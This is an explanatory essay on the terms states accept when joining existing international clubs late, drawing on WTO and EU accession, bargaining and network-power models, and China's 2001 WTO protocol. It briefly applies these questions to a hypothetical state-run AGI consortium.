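# Joining a dominant club late: accession terms, pressure to join, and what they suggest for a single AGI project

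## What it means to join an economic club late

International economic organisations usually start with a few founders, who write the rules. Other states apply later, sometimes decades later, and bargain with the existing members over the terms of entry, which vary widely between states. In 1948, India and Brazil joined the new General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that set trade rules among its members, and both kept protecting their industries heavily. China applied in 1986 and got in only in 2001, after one of the longest and toughest negotiations any applicant has faced, as the political scientists Davis and Wilf recount in *Joining the Club* (2017).

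Part of the gap comes from when each country joined. A "grandfather clause" let the GATT's founders apply a large part of the treaty only as far as their existing laws allowed. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT in 1995, dropped the clause and held every member, in principle, to one set of rules, as the trade lawyer Qin (2003) explains in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System*. So by the end of its talks, China was negotiating to join a stricter organisation than the one India had helped to found.

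But joining late does not by itself lead to harsh terms. South Korea joined the GATT in 1967, nineteen years after the founders and well before it adopted liberal trade policies. The group of members that examined its case met three times, and its ally the United States dropped its initial demands over cars. Former colonies of GATT members could join without negotiation or a vote, and 64 countries did so. Davis and Wilf think politics explains most of this variation, because members ease entry for states whose foreign policy they like and make others wait.

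A *club* is an arrangement among states whose members can keep its benefits from outsiders. An *incumbent* is a state already in the club when another applies, and a *latecomer* is a state that joins after the founders have fixed the rules. *Accession terms* are everything a latecomer must accept or give to join, beyond signing the common rules. When incumbents make a reward such as membership depend on changes in the applicant's policy or law, political scientists call it *conditionality*.

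The *outside option* is what a state gets if it does not join. A government that weighs only gains and losses will accept any terms that leave it better off inside the club than outside. So existing members can ask for more when membership is worth more, and also when staying out is worse. Founders can sometimes make staying out worse by going ahead without the others, an ability the political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

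### Joining the WTO

The GATT began with 23 countries. The WTO had 166 members in August 2024, and 22 more countries were negotiating to join, according to the business guide *What does joining the WTO mean for me?* Qin distinguishes two kinds of duty for members. The rules of conduct, such as those on subsidies or on how a government publishes its trade laws, are meant to be the same for everyone, but each member makes its own market-access commitments, in a schedule of maximum tariffs and service sectors it will open. If a member grants something to one trading partner under its schedule, it must normally grant it to all, a principle known as most-favoured-nation treatment.

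States have joined the WTO in two ways. Under Article XI of its founding agreement (WTO 2021), GATT countries that accepted the new agreements and filed their schedules became original members. Everyone else joins under Article XII, "on terms to be agreed" with the WTO. The two groups are formally equal as members, since the agreement "does not distinguish in any way" between them, according to a WTO decision on accession procedures. But Article XII doesn't limit what the terms may contain, and Qin regards this as a loophole because it lets incumbents write special rules of conduct for a single applicant. Before China's accession, they seldom did so to any great effect. The main text of a typical accession protocol, the document that records the terms, was no more than two pages of standard clauses, and any commitments specific to the applicant appeared in an accompanying report.

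Any state or customs territory that controls its own trade policy may apply to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). Members then set up a working party, which any of them may join. Some have had a handful of members, and Russia's had about 50. The working party as a whole reviews the applicant's laws and asks for changes, while individual members negotiate with the applicant one by one over tariffs and services. Only the applicant makes concessions in these bilateral talks. The concessions add up because the applicant must extend the strictest conditions that any one member obtains to all the others, as FES Geneva (2009), an office of a German political foundation, points out in a fact sheet.

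Ethiopia is at this stage now. The WTO (2026) reported that Ethiopia had signed 11 of its 17 bilateral agreements when its working party met for the eighth time in November 2026. Once all 17 are signed, the WTO's secretariat will merge them into draft schedules for goods and services, which the signatories will check. Meanwhile, members are still sending written questions about Ethiopian law, and the date of the next meeting depends on progress in the talks.

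At the end, the working party adopts the whole package by consensus, meaning that no member objects, according to the US trade office's *WTO Accessions*. The full membership then approves it. The rules require only a two-thirds majority for this last step, but in practice members seek consensus here too. *WTO accession of new Members*, a guide from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), says applicants need the agreement of every existing member.

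A single incumbent can stop an application at the end by objecting to the package, slow it down in the middle by refusing to settle its bilateral talks, or prevent the process from starting. Iran applied in 1996, but the United States would not agree to a working party until 2005. Its official reason each year was that it was still reviewing Iran's trade policies. It relented when it and the European governments wanted something to offer Iran in talks over its nuclear programme. The working party then did little between 2011 and 2015 because members would not agree on a chairperson. Iran caused some of the delay itself by taking four years to submit the required memorandum on its trade policies, but Davis and Wilf have good grounds for treating the case as foreign policy conducted through a trade procedure.

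### Joining the EU

The European Union (EU) requires much more of applicants than the WTO does, and it publishes most of its requirements in advance. Any European state that respects the EU's democratic values may apply. To join, it must meet the Copenhagen criteria, which EU leaders set in 1993. The Council of the EU summarises them in *How EU enlargement works* as stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law and minority rights; a market economy that can withstand competition; and the administrative capacity to apply the *acquis*, meaning all existing EU law.

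Once every member government has accepted a country as a candidate and agreed on a framework for the talks, negotiators divide EU law, the acquis, into policy fields called chapters. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first screens the candidate's law chapter by chapter. It may recommend conditions the candidate must meet before talks on a chapter open, and for most chapters the EU sets further conditions for closing them. The acquis itself is not negotiable, so the two sides mainly negotiate when and how the candidate will apply it.

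The results of the negotiations go into an accession treaty, along with any transitional periods and *safeguard clauses*, which let existing members suspend some of a new member's rights or benefits. The European Parliament must consent to the treaty, and the Council, where the member governments sit, must approve it unanimously. Every member state then ratifies it under its own constitution, by a parliamentary vote or in some cases a referendum. Between signing and joining, the new country can comment on draft EU proposals and speak in EU bodies, but it cannot vote, according to the European Commission's *Steps towards joining*.

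A single member's veto over accession rests largely on custom in the WTO, but in the EU it is part of the procedure and applies at several stages. One government can refuse to open negotiations, refuse to close any individual chapter, block approval of the treaty, or fail to ratify it after everyone has signed. Members can also fail to agree on the yearly review of candidates' progress. In December 2025 only 26 of the 27 supported the text, and the Danish presidency of the Council issued it in its own name.

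Montenegro is the candidate closest to finishing its accession negotiations. On 19 November 2026 it provisionally closed its chapters on taxation and regional policy (Council of the EU, *Enlargement*, 2026). That left ten chapters to close, slightly behind the Commission's timetable, according to The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026).

In the same month, Montenegro faced a different kind of demand. The existing members were drawing up new safeguards, including the power to suspend a new member's voting rights, and unlike the contents of the other chapters, these were not open to negotiation, according to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). Nine days later, the member states' ambassadors broadly backed a ten-year probation period for newcomers as a basis for Montenegro's treaty, according to Euronews'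 *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026). These terms are not yet in a treaty and could still change, but the episode suggests that the published criteria may not cover everything a new member must accept. Montenegro had spent years adjusting its laws to known requirements, and it had little bargaining power left when a new one was added.

### Price, compliance and influence

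What terms a latecomer accepted, whether it follows the rules as a member, and whether it can change them are separate questions. People often assume that a state that accepted hard terms must also be obedient and powerless as a member.

Hungary shows that a country can join on standard terms, be accused of breaking the rules, and still have considerable influence, at least to block decisions. It joined the EU in 2004 and adopted the acquis more or less whole. Under its long-serving prime minister Viktor Orbán, EU institutions accused it for years of breaching the Union's standards on the rule of law. Yet it had the same veto as France or Germany on any question that required unanimity. Blocking a decision is much easier than getting 26 other governments to rewrite a rule, so a member may be strong at one and weak at the other. The press attaches Orbán's name to the new safeguards because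 incumbents that could not easily discipline Hungary are now setting stricter terms for the next country to join.

Price seems the easiest of the three to measure because the terms are written down, but a concession is not always a loss for the government that makes it. Ethiopia's trade minister told the working party in November that membership would be a "legally binding anchor" for reforms, guarding against their reversal by a later government. A minister whose country is applying has good reason to say this, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. Still, some governments may want to be bound in this way, and for them part of the price is a benefit.

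People also disagree about whether it is fair to ask more of latecomers. Before China joined the WTO, some members called it an abuse of economic power to demand more of applicants than of existing members, and warned against creating two classes of member. Others saw no easy answer, since existing members were still adding to their own commitments and could expect something in return. Qin largely sides with the critics, arguing that a system meant to have one set of rules for all should not have rules made for one member.

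Compliance is harder to observe than accession terms, because a state can pass a law and then not apply it. Influence is even harder to observe, because an outsider can't tell whether a latecomer that never proposes a change is powerless or content with the existing rules.

### The AGI consortium as a hypothetical case

The same three questions can be asked about a *monopoly AGI consortium*, a joint project of several states that would be the only one to build or control artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. No such consortium exists as of December 2026, and competing companies develop the leading AI systems. There are proposals for joint projects, though, and most of them would probably begin with a few states and admit others later. This raises the questions of whether the later members would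 accept rules they had not written, and whether they would change those rules after joining.

Nobody has experience of joining an AGI project late, so we have to compare it with joining older clubs. The structure is similar in that founders fix the rules, members can keep the benefits to themselves, and a latecomer negotiates alone against a group that already has what it wants. The comparison is weakest on what a state can do without joining. China could still trade with the world while it waited, and its trade grew from 25% of its national income in 1986 to 43% in 2001, all while it was outside the club. A state shut out of a true monopoly would have no other supplier. This suggests that latecomers would have to accept harsher terms than China did, perhaps much harsher, but we can't work out how much harsher from trade history.

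No single kind of evidence is good enough to rely on alone. Formal models of bargaining show why a state might join a club it dislikes, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions about what states want and what alternatives they have. Accession treaties and protocols give the exact terms but don't show whether states kept to them. Statistical comparisons cover many applicants, but they use observational data, and states choose when to apply, so Davis and Wilf rightly don't claim a definitive causal finding from theirs.

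To estimate what a country loses by staying outside a club, researchers have to estimate how it would have fared as a member. Davis and Wilf give the illustration that China's trade in 2001 might have been more than twice as large had it joined by 1989, but their figure applies an average effect, estimated across many countries, to one very unusual country. Case histories can follow a single government through years of reform, delay and refusal, but researchers tend to choose dramatic cases. Technology clubs are closest in subject to the AGI case, but there are very few of them. Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States led from the 1960s, has a peculiar history, and Pax Silica, the current US-led partnership on AI supply chains, is too new to have much of a record on members' compliance.

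## Models of why states join on terms they dislike

Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, argued that some members of voluntary international organisations lose substantially compared with the time before the organisation existed, and that they join and stay anyway. By the 1990s, most scholars of international cooperation assumed that such organisations were *Pareto improvements*, meaning that they made somebody better off and nobody worse off. No state has to join the WTO or the EU, and a government that signs an accession treaty could have refused. This seems to imply that every member expects to gain.

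Neoliberals study how institutions help states to cooperate, neorealists study power, and the two schools disagree about a great deal. Cafruny (2001), in a review also titled *Ruling the World*, summarises Gruber's complaint that both tended to assume that everyone who signs an agreement benefits from it.

### Go-it-alone power

Gruber argues that forming a club changes the alternative to joining it. Before the club exists, a government compares membership with the status quo. Suppose a few other states can profit from a club among themselves, whoever else joins. Once they form it, trade and investment shift towards the members, and an outsider loses part of what it had. It can't get this back by refusing to join, because its old position depended on the others having no club. It can now choose only between membership and exclusion. If membership is less bad, the outsider will join voluntarily,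 even though it may still be worse off than before the founders acted.

Go-it-alone power differs from ordinary coercion because the founders don't have to threaten anyone, or even wish the outsider any harm. The losers stay because many of the winners would go on benefiting without them, so leaving would not bring the old situation back.

Founders have this power only if a small club is better for them than no club. If they need the outsider to make the project worthwhile, they can't credibly threaten to go ahead without it, and the outsider can hold out for terms at least as good as what it already had.

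Gruber's main case in trade is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Canada and Mexico launched in 1994. According to *No Turning Back* (2016), Mexico asked the United States for a bilateral agreement because Canada already had one. Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments both entered NAFTA without being bullied, although they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" it. In this account, Mexico feared that Canadian firms would have better access to the American market than Mexican ones. Canada then faced the prospect that the United States and Mexico would sign without it, which would force it to share its privileged access with no say over the terms.

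The evidence fits Canada better than Mexico. According to Cameron's *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, Canadian politicians expected neither large economic benefits nor more political influence from a three-way agreement. They already had what they wanted from the older deal. Being a founder of that earlier club did not protect Canada from pressure to join the next one.

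In the autumn of 1989, Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, said publicly that Mexico should stay out of the US–Canadian agreement because its economy was so different from the other two. He later changed his position, and told a French reporter that the world was changing quickly and "I've had to follow the rhythm of the world", as The New York Review of Books recounts. We would expect a public refusal followed by an application if Gruber's argument is right. But Salinas may have been thinking of changes other than the US–Canadian agreement. The Wilson Center's *Long NAFTA and Now* attributes the decision mainly to the end of the Cold War and to Mexico's debt crisis and recessions in the 1980s. If Mexico turned north because Europe was changing, then the United States and Canada had not taken away its old position, which was disappearing anyway.

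Mexico's government may also have wanted to be bound. *No Turning Back* describes Mexico as seeking to lock in its market reforms, and therefore willing to give up developing-country status in the talks. Ethiopia's trade minister made the same argument about the WTO. Salinas could well have disliked parts of the deal but welcomed the lock-in, in which case it is hard to say whether "Mexico" was worse off.

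Gruber's other case is European monetary integration. The European Monetary System, which began in 1979, kept the exchange rates of participating currencies within agreed bands, and the later monetary union replaced national currencies with the euro. If Germany and its closest partners link their currencies, a government with a weaker currency, such as Italy's, no longer has the option of a Europe without linked currencies. It can only join or stand alone next to a bloc of its main trading partners. The pull was weaker on Britain, which stayed out of the exchange-rate mechanism until 1990, left it in 1992 and never adopted the euro. Go-it-alone power works on states that lose a lot by staying out, and Britain's governments evidently thought they could bear the loss.

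### A worked bargain

The terms depend on what each side can do without the other. Suppose an outsider had 100 units of income before the founders formed the club. Now the outsider gets 70 and the incumbents get 120 if they fail to reach a deal, and the two sides get 215 in total if they reach one.

Without a deal the two sides have 190 between them, so a deal creates a surplus of 25. If they split the surplus equally, each side gets 12.5 on top of its fallback. The outsider's payoff is

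(total with a deal + outsider's fallback − incumbents' fallback) / 2 = (215 + 70 − 120) / 2 = 82.5.

The outsider is 12.5 better off joining than staying out, but 17.5 worse off than before the club existed. Most arguments about whether accession was "voluntary" or "forced" use only one of these comparisons.

The outsider can get better terms in two ways. It can improve its fallback, for instance by finding other trading partners, or it can be so useful to the incumbents that its refusal hurts them.

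| Case | Outsider without a deal | Incumbents without a deal | Surplus | Outsider with a deal | Incumbents with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 120 | 25 | 82.5 | 132.5 |
| Better outside option | 90 | 120 | 5 | 92.5 | 122.5 |
| Refusal hurts the incumbents | 70 | 100 | 45 | 92.5 | 122.5 |

A change of 20 in either fallback moves the terms by 10, so the outsider ends up with 92.5 in both cases. But with an outside option of 90, it gains only 2.5 by joining and would lose little by walking away, while with an outside option of 70, it gains 22.5, and a collapse of the talks would badly hurt both it and the incumbents.

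Skilled negotiation can't always make up for the outsider's losses. In the starting case, the outsider has already lost 30 and the deal creates a surplus of only 25, so even capturing all of it would leave the outsider with 95, below its original 100. If the incumbents could instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the outsider would get barely more than 70.

The club can also form when it leaves the world poorer. The founders will go ahead alone as long as they had less than 120 before. If they had 118, the two sides started with a total of 218 and would have only 215 in the complete club, but everyone would still sign. The outsider could in principle have paid the founders to drop the idea, but it would have needed to make the offer early and trust them to keep their word.

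The formula assumes that each side is a single actor that knows all the numbers, and that the two sides can divide the total however they like, through money or other concessions. It also assumes that both would really carry out their fallbacks and that there is only one outsider. Real accessions only partly meet these assumptions. The equal split is also a convention, and probably generous to a single applicant facing a club that is in no hurry. The most important number is the outsider's fallback. If the club controlled something the outsider could get nowhere else, so that the outsider's fallback was 10 rather than 70, the same formula would give the outsider 52.5, and it would be more eager to join.

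### Dominoes and thresholds

A club usually faces several outsiders, and each new member changes the position of those still outside. The economist Richard Baldwin built his domino theory of trade blocs on this. When a bloc forms, deepens or takes in a member, exporters in the countries outside lose sales to competitors inside, so they lobby their governments to join. A government that had been nearly indifferent now applies. If it gets in, the bloc is bigger and exporters in the remaining countries are at a greater disadvantage. One unusual event can therefore set off a series of applications.

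Baldwin argues in *The Causes of Regionalism* that events in North America and Europe don't fit the usual explanation for the spread of regional agreements, which was that governments had tired of slow global trade talks and the United States had converted to regional deals. Mexico's request for a deal after the US–Canadian agreement seems to fit his domino theory, in which one agreement prompts other governments to apply. The theory explains when governments apply but leaves open whether their countries lose by joining. Joining may have been a good policy that protected industries had blocked for years, until exporters became strong enough to overcome them. Gruber's argument requires the stronger claim that the government would have preferred that no bloc existed.

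The same kind of cascade can come from a *network effect*, in which membership becomes more valuable, or staying out more harmful, as more states join. Suppose the value of membership is 4 units times the number of states already in the club. Five outsiders have joining costs of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 units, which differ because some would have to change their laws and industries more than others.

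With three founders, membership is worth 12, so the outsider whose cost is 10 joins. The club now has four members, and membership is worth 16 to the state whose cost is 14, so it joins too. The value then rises to 20, 24 and 28, each time just enough for the next state, until all five have joined. With two founders, membership is worth only 8 and nobody joins. Agreeing to join together would not help the five either. In a club of seven, each member would have six partners and membership would be worth 24, so the state with a cost of 26 would leave. That would cut the value to 20, so the state with a cost of 22 would leave next, and the other three would follow.

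So one extra founder makes the difference between everybody joining the club and nobody joining, although the outsiders are the same in both cases. It is therefore risky to infer late joiners' preferences from the fact that they joined.

Timing also affects how much the club can charge. The state with a cost of 10 gains only 2 by joining a club of three, so the founders can't charge it more than that. It also has some leverage, because none of the others will join before it does. If it joins a club of seven instead, it gains 18, and the members could charge it nearly all of that. Three founders might therefore find it worthwhile to leave this state until last. They could pay each of the other four outsiders 2 to cover its shortfall, 8 in total, and then charge the last state up to 18. If that state had joined at the start, it would have ended up with the same seven partners and kept most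 of the 18.

The arithmetic treats every member as equally valuable, which is wrong for a club that includes the United States. It also makes membership more valuable with every new member, but in a club where every member has a veto, each new one makes decisions harder, and incumbents may start to want fewer members. The states in the example consider only the current membership. A government that foresaw the cascade would join earlier, or at least take it into account when bargaining.

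### Free choices without an acceptable alternative

In Gruber's model, the founders make a decision that changes everyone else's options. The political theorist David Singh Grewal considers cases where nobody in particular makes that decision. In *Network Power*, a 2008 Carnegie Council lecture on his book of the same name, he uses *standard* to mean any shared convention that lets people or states deal with one another, such as a language, a system of measurement or a set of trade rules. A standard becomes more useful as more people use it, and its spread can gradually eliminate the alternatives. Grewal calls this combination *network power*. For example, people learn English mainly because of who else speaks it, and each new speaker adds to the pressure on the rest.

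Grewal distinguishes between free and voluntary choice, as Guzzini (2009) explains in the review *Network Power*. A country that adopts a dominant standard makes a real decision, which Grewal calls free, but the decision is not voluntary if the country had no acceptable alternative. Gruber compares membership with the world before the club, which in the bargaining example means comparing 82.5 with 100, whereas Grewal considers how bad it is to stay outside and get 70. A poor country could therefore become much richer by joining and still have had no acceptable alternative, while a rich country could lose from the club's existence but still be able to live outside it.

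The WTO is one of Grewal's examples. Under the GATT, adopting a judgment against a country required a consensus that included that country. The WTO reversed this rule in 1995, so a ruling stands unless everyone agrees to reject it. The organisation had become much more demanding, but states kept applying. In Public Ethics Radio's *Transcript of Episode 8, David Singh Grewal on Network Power* (2009), Grewal attributes this to the pull of the network rather than the merits of the rules, and cites the failure of later trade talks as a sign that members were unhappy with the rules. The failed talks are weak evidence of this, because a government can be content with the rules it has and still object to more of them. Enforceable rulings might even attract small countries, which can't retaliate effectively on their own.

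Network power is strongest where a standard is easy to adopt, hard to change and incompatible with its rivals. Clubs differ in how compatible they are with rivals. A country can sign free trade agreements with several partners at once, but it can't run its own tariff policy while belonging to the EU's customs union, which has a single external tariff. Some standards may eventually stop depending on the states that spread them. Grewal thinks English may have passed this "threshold of inevitability", so that people would go on using it even if the United States disappeared. Many clubs could not survive the loss of their dominant member. NAFTA, for example, would have attracted very few applicants without the American market.

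Reviewers found little new in the basic mechanism. Wong, in *Review Essay*, calls the link between a network's size and the power of its standard a "pedestrian observation". Guzzini agrees that the separate ideas are familiar but values the way Grewal combines them. The criticism of the mechanism is fair, since economists had described it long before. It applies less to the distinction between free and voluntary choices, which explains why a government can apply eagerly to a club it resents. The main difficulty is that no formula determines when an alternative is too poor to count as acceptable.

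### Why founders start small

Founders of a club often don't invite everyone at the beginning, even when the club is good for everyone. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) offers an explanation that doesn't require any state to be made worse off. States that want close cooperation may do best to start among themselves and admit others one after another, according to how much cooperation each wants. This softens the usual trade-off between having many members and having demanding rules. Downs and colleagues tested the idea on the history of the EU and on twenty environmental agreements.

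Suppose five governments want cooperation at levels 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If all five write the rules by majority vote, they settle on 6, the middle position. If the three keenest write the rules first, they settle on 8. If later changes require unanimity, the other two can't lower the level after joining, but they still join if level 8 is better for them than staying out. The order of entry therefore makes cooperation in the club deeper than it would have been if all five had founded it together.

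Grewal describes almost the same procedure but reaches the opposite conclusion. Between 1995 and 1998, the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried to negotiate a Multilateral Agreement on Investment. Some negotiators said they kept the talks within the OECD to get a "high-standards" agreement. Brazil and a few others attended as observers, and the negotiators expected to open the treaty to other countries later. Each of these countries would then have decided separately whether to accept terms that the main sources of capital had already fixed. In an interview, the Carnegie Council's *Networks Power Globalization* (2008), Grewal calls this use of network power wrong. The talks collapsed amid public protest, so nobody found out how many developing countries would have signed.

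Founders may also start with a small group so they can demand more from later members. Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2007), in *Negotiating free trade*, model a leading country that can negotiate with two followers together or one at a time. Its choice depends on how a deal between two countries affects the third.

Suppose a leader and two followers each have an income of 100 without an agreement, and free trade among all three would raise their total income to 330. The leader makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. If it negotiates with both followers together, either can end the talks and keep 100, so the leader has to give each of them 100 and keeps 130. Suppose instead that it signs with one follower first, forming a two-country bloc that would have a total income of 220 and cut the third country's income to 80. The first follower still gets 100, because the bloc can't form without its signature.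 The second would have only 80 if it refused to join, so it accepts 80, and the leader keeps 150. Both cases end in free trade among all three countries, but signing with one follower first shifts 20 from the last country to the leader.

The result reverses when a bloc helps outsiders, for instance by lowering the world price of something they import. Then a follower that waits can ask for more, and the leader prefers to negotiate with everybody at once. Aghion and colleagues show that trade agreements can help or hurt outsiders, so joining late does not always weaken a country's position. When special interests have enough influence over policy, the leader may prefer to stop at two members and never make the remaining country an offer. The leader also has to offer its followers more if it can turn to the second after the first refuses, or if it can't commit itself to what it promised the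 first.

Members can transfer gains in forms other than money. Aghion and colleagues count the political reforms that others expected of Mexico before NAFTA as one such transfer. Many accession terms may be transfers of this kind, although some exist because the club would not work without them.

Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the trade-off between many members and demanding rules comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same level of policy. If members can adopt different levels, the trade-off disappears for many problems. WTO members already do this with their separate tariff schedules. So when founders could have allowed different obligations but kept others out anyway, it is less likely that they started small for the more innocent reason of protecting demanding rules, and more likely that they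 wanted a better bargain.

### What would tell the explanations apart

In both Gruber's model and the older theories of mutual gain, a state joins when membership is better than exclusion, so an accession can't show which is right. Harsh terms can't either, since a state may receive a small share of a large gain. The theories differ over how membership compares with a world in which the club had never formed, and nobody can observe that comparison directly. Estimates of what a state loses by staying outside help only partly. In the bargaining example, they would show that the outsider loses 12.5 by staying out, but not that it used to have 100.

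The most useful evidence is probably what governments wanted, especially in private, before the founders acted. If a government had proposed a similar club itself, mutual gain is the more likely explanation. If it argued against the whole idea and applied only after others had gone ahead, with little change at home, that favours Gruber's model. If it applied after a crisis or a change of government, whatever its neighbours were doing, that suggests its leaders wanted to lock in reforms. If friendly states get in quickly while states with equally attractive markets wait, political ties may matter more than they do in any of these models.

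Another test is how a reluctant member behaves when the club might dissolve. A government that joined only in self-defence should be relieved if the club ends. When President Trump threatened to take the United States out of NAFTA in 2017, Canada and Mexico worked to keep it. This counts somewhat against Gruber, but by then firms in all three countries had spent more than twenty years building factories around the agreement, so ending it would not have restored the position of 1993. The test therefore works well only in the first few years.

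Researchers would need to compare similar countries that joined at different times to separate the two reasons for starting small. If Downs and colleagues are right, late entrants are states that initially wanted less cooperation, and they join as their policies move towards the club's. If the bargaining motive matters more, a late entrant makes more concessions than an early one with the same policies. This comparison is difficult for the WTO because its general rules became stricter while applicants were waiting.

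The models also tend to leave out what excluded states might do together. Balance-of-power theorists expect weaker states to combine against a stronger group. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions when such theories predict otherwise, but disagrees with his reasons for the decline of balancing and the growth of institutions. The dispute affects the terms of entry because if outsiders could form a club worth 90 to each of them rather than 70, they would get better terms from the first club, even if they all eventually joined it.

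Britain dropped out of the talks that led to the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, and argued for a looser free trade area instead. When the six founders went ahead, Britain and six other countries set up their own club, the European Free Trade Association, in 1960. Britain applied to join the Community the following year but got in only in 1973, together with Denmark. Portugal, Austria and Sweden followed later. Britain's stated preferences before the founders acted fit Gruber's account, and the later departures from the association look like Baldwin's domino effect. But Norway and Switzerland, also members of the association, are still outside the EU.

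## What China agreed to when it joined the WTO

The terms on which China joined the WTO in 2001 are public, detailed and unusually demanding, so they are an obvious place to look for signs of pressure on a latecomer. In *WTO Reform and China*, Gao (2021) calls them the most complicated accession package in the organisation's history.

The Republic of China signed the GATT in 1948 as a founding member. It then lost the civil war and retreated to Taiwan, where it could no longer deliver the tariff cuts it had promised on goods entering the mainland. The United States threatened to end the Republic's most-favoured-nation treatment, and the Republic withdrew in 1950. In 1986, the People's Republic applied to resume this membership. The preamble of the final protocol, the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), mentions that China was an original member of the GATT, but China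 entered under Article XII like any other new member.

China might have entered on easier terms in 1989. The working party was ready to start drafting early that year, but the talks stalled after the Chinese government's crackdown on protesters in June and resumed only in 1992. By then the Cold War was over, and China had lost its value to the West as a reformer within the communist bloc. The former Soviet countries also wanted to join, and Western governments asked more of China partly because its terms might become a template for those countries. China was also exporting much more, which worried producers in both rich and poor countries. The delay probably made the terms stricter, but China had also changed, and we can't separate the two effects.

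President Jiang Zemin set three principles for the talks: the WTO would be incomplete without China, China should join as a developing country, and its rights and obligations should balance. Gao thinks China failed to achieve most of this. For example, it gave up several exemptions for developing countries and accepted a cap on certain farm subsidies of 8.5% of the value of production. The usual cap for developing countries is 10%.

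China also committed to opening 100 service sub-sectors, compared with an average of 54 for developing countries and 108 for developed ones, according to *Setting the Stage* (Gao, Raess and Zeng, 2023). It agreed to cut its average tariff from 43%, by Gao's figure, to about 10%. But the average tariff it actually charged had already fallen to 15.3% by 2001, so most of the reduction came before China joined. Every applicant makes commitments to open its markets, but members also wrote rules of conduct for China alone.

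### A protocol with its own rules

Article XII's open-ended wording closely follows the GATT's accession article, under which Poland, Romania and Hungary had accepted special rules for their centrally planned economies. So the WTO's founders adopted uniform rules but kept an entry clause that allowed exceptions.

The main text of China's protocol is 11 pages long, compared with the usual two, according to Qin. The protocol also has nine annexes and incorporates 143 of the 343 paragraphs in the working party's report. These paragraphs bind China as firmly as the protocol itself. Many of the provisions only commit China to follow rules that already bind all WTO members, so the length alone proves little. The rest either add duties or take away protections.

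A *WTO-plus obligation* is a duty that a joining state takes on beyond the general WTO agreements. Other states had accepted such obligations before China. Of the 15 other entrants Qin compared, 14 promised to join, or start talks on joining, a separate agreement on government procurement that is optional for existing members. The former communist countries among them also agreed to keep reporting on their privatisation programmes. China's obligations went much further, and Qin sorts them into seven areas.

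| Area | What the general rules require | An example of what China added |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish trade laws | Translate all of them, including local ones, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of their taking effect |
| Judicial review | Provide independent review of official decisions, with allowances for different legal systems | Let the people and firms affected appeal to a court in every case |
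| Uniform administration | Take "reasonable measures" to make local governments comply | Annul conflicting local rules and run a complaints system for uneven enforcement |
| National treatment | Treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones | Treat foreign firms no worse than Chinese ones when they buy energy, transport and other inputs |
| Foreign investment | Avoid a few conditions that distort trade in goods | Approve investments without demanding technology transfer or protecting Chinese competitors |
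| Market economy | No particular economic system | Let markets set prices, apart from a list of exceptions such as salt, tobacco and natural gas |
| Transitional review | A general policy review, every four years for a country of China's size | Eight yearly reviews of compliance, then a final one by the tenth year |

Any member can bring a case against China for breaking one of these promises. WTO law presumes that a breach harms the complaining member, so China would have to prove that the breach did no harm.

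Some of the obligations exist because the WTO would work badly without them. Its rules depend on prices carrying information and firms responding to them, and neither could be safely assumed in a country still moving away from central planning. China therefore promised to let markets set most prices and to stay out of the commercial decisions of state-owned firms. Established market economies had never made such a promise, but they mostly behaved that way already, so Qin doesn't consider China's burden heavier than theirs in this respect.

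The investment obligations are harder to explain in this way. The WTO had no general rules on foreign investment, so China did not need to liberalise it to comply with WTO rules. The OECD's talks on an investment treaty had collapsed, and many developing countries wanted to keep control of their own policies. In the accession talks, the countries that invested most in China got it to make some of the commitments they could not get from the whole membership. This looks like the kind of transfer from latecomer to incumbents that the bargaining models predict.

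Other obligations were badly drafted. One required China to translate its laws and rules, which more than 20 national bodies and every province could issue. The central government might need months to collect the local ones, let alone translate them. By December 2002 the US trade office was reporting that China had fallen behind on translation, and Qin considered a breach almost certain. In another binding paragraph, China promised Chinese and foreign firms in China the "same treatment", without any limits. China's representative had listed limits in the preceding paragraph, but they are not binding because the final list of incorporated paragraphs left that one out.

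The yearly reviews were mainly an American demand. In the first round, in 2002, China refused to give written answers to questions from the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada, arguing that the protocol did not require them. The round ended without a conclusion on China's record. An obligation that looks severe can therefore be weak in practice if the state under review does only what the text requires.

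### Protections China gave up

A *WTO-minus right* is a protection that ordinary members have and a joining state gives up, wholly or for a time. Most of those China gave up concern trade remedies, the extra duties and limits that a country may impose on imports that harm its producers. The table also includes the yearly reviews, which are WTO-plus obligations, because they too had an end date.

| Provision | What it allowed | End date |
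|---|---|---|
| Section 15(a), anti-dumping | Other members could disregard Chinese prices and costs | 11 December 2016 for the key sub-clause |
| Section 15(b), subsidies | Other members could measure Chinese subsidies against conditions outside China | None |
| Section 16, product-specific safeguard | Other members could limit imports from China alone | 11 December 2013 |
| Working party report, paragraph 242, textile safeguard | Other members could apply a special safeguard to Chinese textiles | End of 2008 |
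| Section 18, transitional review | The WTO reviewed China's compliance | 2011 |

For the textile safeguard, Qin gives an end date of 1 January 2009, while Gao and colleagues give 11 December 2008.

Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, which is usually its price at home. Suppose a Chinese factory sells a chair for $80 both in China and in Europe. If investigators use the Chinese price, they find no dumping. If they decide that Chinese prices are unreliable and use a price of $120 from another country, they find dumping of $40, which can justify a duty of 40/80, or 50%. Section 15(a) allowed them to use another country's price unless the Chinese producers "clearly" showed that market conditions prevailed in their industry. China could end the arrangement early by proving, under the importing country's law, that it was a market economy.

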